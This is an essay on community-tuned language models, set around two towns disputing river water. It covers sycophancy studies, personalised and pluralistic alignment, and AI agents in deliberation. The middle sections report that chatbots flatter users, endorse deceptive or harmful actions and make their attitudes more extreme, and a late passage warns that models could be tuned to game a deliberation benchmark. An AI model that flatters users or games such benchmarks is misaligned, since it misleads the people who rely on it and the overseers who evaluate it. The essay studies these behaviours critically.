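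These results suggest that people can learn about strangers from a speaker unlike themselves, since the positive emotion associated with Americans' empathy came from talking to the unmatched chatbot. But the Latin Americans' complaints suggest that a speaker needs to know something about the listener's circumstances. Aristotle's advice to study an audience fits both findings better than a requirement that speaker and listener be alike.

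### Why a community's model may flatter it

Raters often like answers that agree with them, so tuning can reward a model for agreeing. Researchers call the resulting tendency *sycophancy*. Using raters from both communities may partly correct it, because an answer that praises the upstream town's generosity will annoy raters from downstream. If all the raters live upstream, they are unlikely to object to that answer.

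In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint, Steve Rathje and colleagues report experiments in which people talked briefly with chatbots about divisive political topics. Flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People also thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* describes three trials with about 3,000 people, but reports that disagreeable chatbots did not make attitudes less extreme, so the effect of flattery is better established than the benefit of disagreement.

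Rathje and colleagues also separated two things that flattering chatbots do. Presenting facts from only one side made attitudes more extreme, whereas validating the user made the conversation more enjoyable. This suggests that a model with a local voice could greet upstream growers warmly and take their worries seriously without making them more extreme, as long as it also told them how much water grain needs. Its makers would have to resist some commercial pressure to leave this out, though, because people might think the model biased for mentioning it.

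A second set of experiments concerned personal quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. Three experiments with 2,405 participants measured the consequences. In some of them, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read either a flattering response or a critical but polite one. A single flattering exchange left people surer that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship, but they still trusted and preferred the flattering models. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that this gives companies a perverse incentive, because the harmful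 feature also keeps people using the product.

The quarrels were between individuals, so we can only guess how far the result applies to towns. But if upstream families asked their own model whether they had to apologise for closing the sluices, a flattering answer would make them less likely to apologise, and the downstream families may be waiting for an apology.

Flattery can mislead even someone who reasons carefully. Suppose a grower thinks it 60 per cent likely that grain can survive on half its usual water, and he believes his model is right four times in five. If the model's answer matches his view, he should raise his estimate to 86 per cent. If he asks again and treats a second matching answer as new evidence, he will reach 96 per cent. But if the model confirms whatever its users suggest, its answers give him no evidence, and he should have stayed at 60. His neighbours cannot correct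 him if they have all asked the same model, and he will mistake their views for independent evidence.

### The case for a town's own model

A model tuned to everyone may still favour one group. *Alignment* means making a model's behaviour reflect human intentions and values. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that in practice it mostly reflects the values of a narrow group in rich Western countries, and that companies then present those values as universal. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) add in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that most earlier alignment work relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people. They cite a system that gave priority to Western and American customs when someone asked what a wedding looks like. An upstream resident who asks how to prepare her grandmother's funeral reasonably wants an answer that starts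 from upstream rites, and nobody downstream loses anything if she gets one.

Communities may also have a right to choose their AI systems' goals themselves. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people flourish, but worry that companies would then impose their own idea of a good life. They therefore distinguish guidance that users have authorised from goals set by others, and recommend many centres of oversight instead of one. This is a good argument for letting the upstream town choose its model's goals in matters that mainly concern the town. It is less clear who in the town gives consent. If orchard owners control the council, labourers who own no trees may find that "the community's values" are their employers' values.

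Consulting people doesn't necessarily give them control either. Peter and Devlin describe how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans. These overlapped little with Anthropic's own, but the company adopted only one of the public's principles in later models. Peter and Devlin want communities to have real influence over tuning, but they also want the tuned system to leave room for conflicting views within a community, because they think cultures develop through internal argument.

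*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more surprising argument for tailored models. It analyses a market in which every company wants to steer users towards actions that suit the company. Companies first commit to how their models will converse, and users then choose a model. If companies can tailor their models to each user, competition gives every user nearly as good a result as a perfectly aligned model with the information that all the companies share. The main condition is, roughly, that each user's interests are a weighted mixture of what the companies want from that user, with no negative weights.

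The result can fail if each company must offer everyone the same model. A company may then withhold useful information from all its users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it. For example, a company that sells both fruit trees and grain seed might not mention a coming drought, because the warning would help its sales upstream but hurt them downstream. If companies could offer separate models, a competitor could win over the growers by warning them.

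Two assumptions limit what this proves. The analysis assumes that users find out which model serves them best, but people in the flattery experiments preferred the models that distorted their judgement. It also assumes that each user's result depends only on that user's own choice and the state of the world, whereas on the river it depends on what the other town does too. A model could serve every upstream grower perfectly by telling him how to take more water, and this would count as a success under the theorem.

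### What the town might lose

Kirk and colleagues compare personalised models with personalised news and social media, which can reinforce people's biases and divide them into separate audiences. They think many of the same risks apply to models for small communities. If the upstream model keeps supplying arguments for keeping the water, it could make its users more extreme, much as one-sided discussions do in like-minded groups. It would also be available at any hour and never run out of arguments.

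A town could also lose practice at talking with strangers. An upstream grower who wants to know how grain copes with drought might ask the model instead of a downstream miller. The model's answer may be more accurate, but the grower won't learn what makes a miller angry, and the miller won't learn that at least one grower is curious about grain. Experiments that last a few minutes cannot measure this loss, but the finding that flattery makes people less willing to repair a quarrel gives some reason to take it seriously.

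A locally tuned model should be compared with what people would do without it. Many growers never spoke to a miller, and they may have learned all they know about the downstream town from speeches meant to strengthen their own side. For them, a local model that stated the downstream case fairly would be an improvement. So the strongest objections apply to models that filter out the neighbours' facts and arguments, and much less to models that only use the community's way of speaking.

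### Other ways to handle disagreement

*Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI systems to serve or represent people whose values conflict. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes several goals that researchers often mix up.

A model can present the range of views that people reasonably hold. If asked about the drought, it would explain the arguments for saving the orchards, for equal cuts and perhaps for supplying each town's drinking water first. Users in both towns would then have seen the same arguments before they met. This approach fits deliberative theory better than the alternatives do. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a list of views does not help a grower who must soon decide whether to plant.

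Steering on request leaves the choice to the user. A grower preparing for a joint meeting could ask the model to argue as a grain farmer would, and practise replying. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may respond to such a request with a stereotype instead of the group's observed opinions. Steering also helps only people who ask for it, and those who most need to hear the other side may be the least likely to ask.

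Another goal is to match a population's distribution of opinion. If 70 per cent of people favour equal cuts, the model should favour them in 70 per cent of its answers. In symbols, the aim is

*P*_model(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*_human(*y* | *x*, *g*)

for each answer *y* to a question *x* in a group *g*. The choice of group matters a great deal. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups that prefer an option at rates of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the groups, predicting 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, still gets the overall average of 0.5 exactly right. It looks perfect for the whole population and is wrong by 0.6 for each group. Matching opinions is also more useful for predicting a vote than for giving advice, because the number of people who hold a view tells a grower little about whether it is correct.

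Wu and Bodhwani found far more research on steering and matching than on presenting a range of views. Only 4 of the 38 entries in their classification cover the latter, and all 4 treat the population as a whole, so there is little direct evidence on whether models can present the full range of opinion within a particular country or subgroup.

In Modular Pluralism, a system that Wu and Bodhwani mention, a general model draws on smaller models trained for particular communities. It can summarise their answers together or use the model that best fits a request. Under this arrangement, each town could maintain its own model and let the other town question it. Each would then have some control over how its neighbours hear its case, which neither has when a single company writes both sides. But the models would still have to represent their communities' views accurately, and Lin and Wei's results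 suggest that this is hard to achieve with small models.

*The Deliberative Deficit* gives reasons not to let the two models settle the matter between themselves. It reports 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents considered topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents completed surveys before and after, and in two thirds of the runs they held a discussion in between. At the start, the spread of views was 6.5 among the agents and 18.8 among people. A second measure tested whether pairs of participants who weighed the considerations alike also ranked the policies alike. Participants can score well on this without agreeing, as long as their disagreements about policy follow from their disagreements about reasons. Human assemblies gained 0.099 on this measure on average, while agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained about 0.029 and did worst on ethically contested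 topics.

The agents were polite and justified what they said about as well as people did, so a council that read only the transcripts could overrate them. Giving them different characters, based on real survey answers, raised the initial spread to 27.7 in a pilot of 60 runs but did not improve the reasoning score. The agents' views on the considerations moved closer together, but their rankings of policies did not. In human assemblies on the same topics, the rankings converged more. The agents had only two rounds of discussion, whereas citizens' assemblies often last for days. Later models may also do better. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that an upstream model and a downstream model would change their minds as residents of the two towns would.

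AI can also supply perspectives that a group lacks. The student assembly that Fulay and Roy studied was well suited to this, because its members had volunteered and already cared about sustainability. The members thought the invented characters' objections were more useful than the tool's suggested questions, which were often too general. After the first day, the members also reported more empathy with people who disagreed with them, but they had taken part in other discussions that day, and there was no control group. *The Deliberative Deficit* objects to treating such characters as representatives. It cites a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025) in which 54 language models took the same surveys as 526 people from past assemblies, and the models' reasoning fell short of the human standard in 19 of 24 cases. An upstream group could still use a simulated grain farmer to find gaps in its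 argument, as long as it then put the argument to a real farmer.

These methods all concern what a model says, whereas the benchmark from Hewitt and colleagues compares how a model changes people's opinions with how deliberative polls change them. Nobody has to agree beforehand on which opinions are right. The towns could hold a deliberative poll about the river and then check whether each town's model moves its users' opinions in a similar direction to the poll. If upstream residents at the poll moved towards equal cuts but the upstream model moved its users towards saving the orchards, the council should find out which facts the model had left out.

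Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain why their chatbots, unlike the polls, did not bring political opponents closer together, though they did not test this. They acknowledge that all their participants were American and that deliberative polls come from a Western liberal tradition, so upstream elders might reject the standard itself. A model could also sometimes improve on a poll by supplying a fact that nobody in the room knew.

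They also advise against training models to do well on the benchmark. A company that knew the poll's results could tune its model to push people towards the same opinions without giving them the reasons that had persuaded the participants. The towns would do better to test the models before sharing the results with the companies, and to hold a new poll when the river changed.
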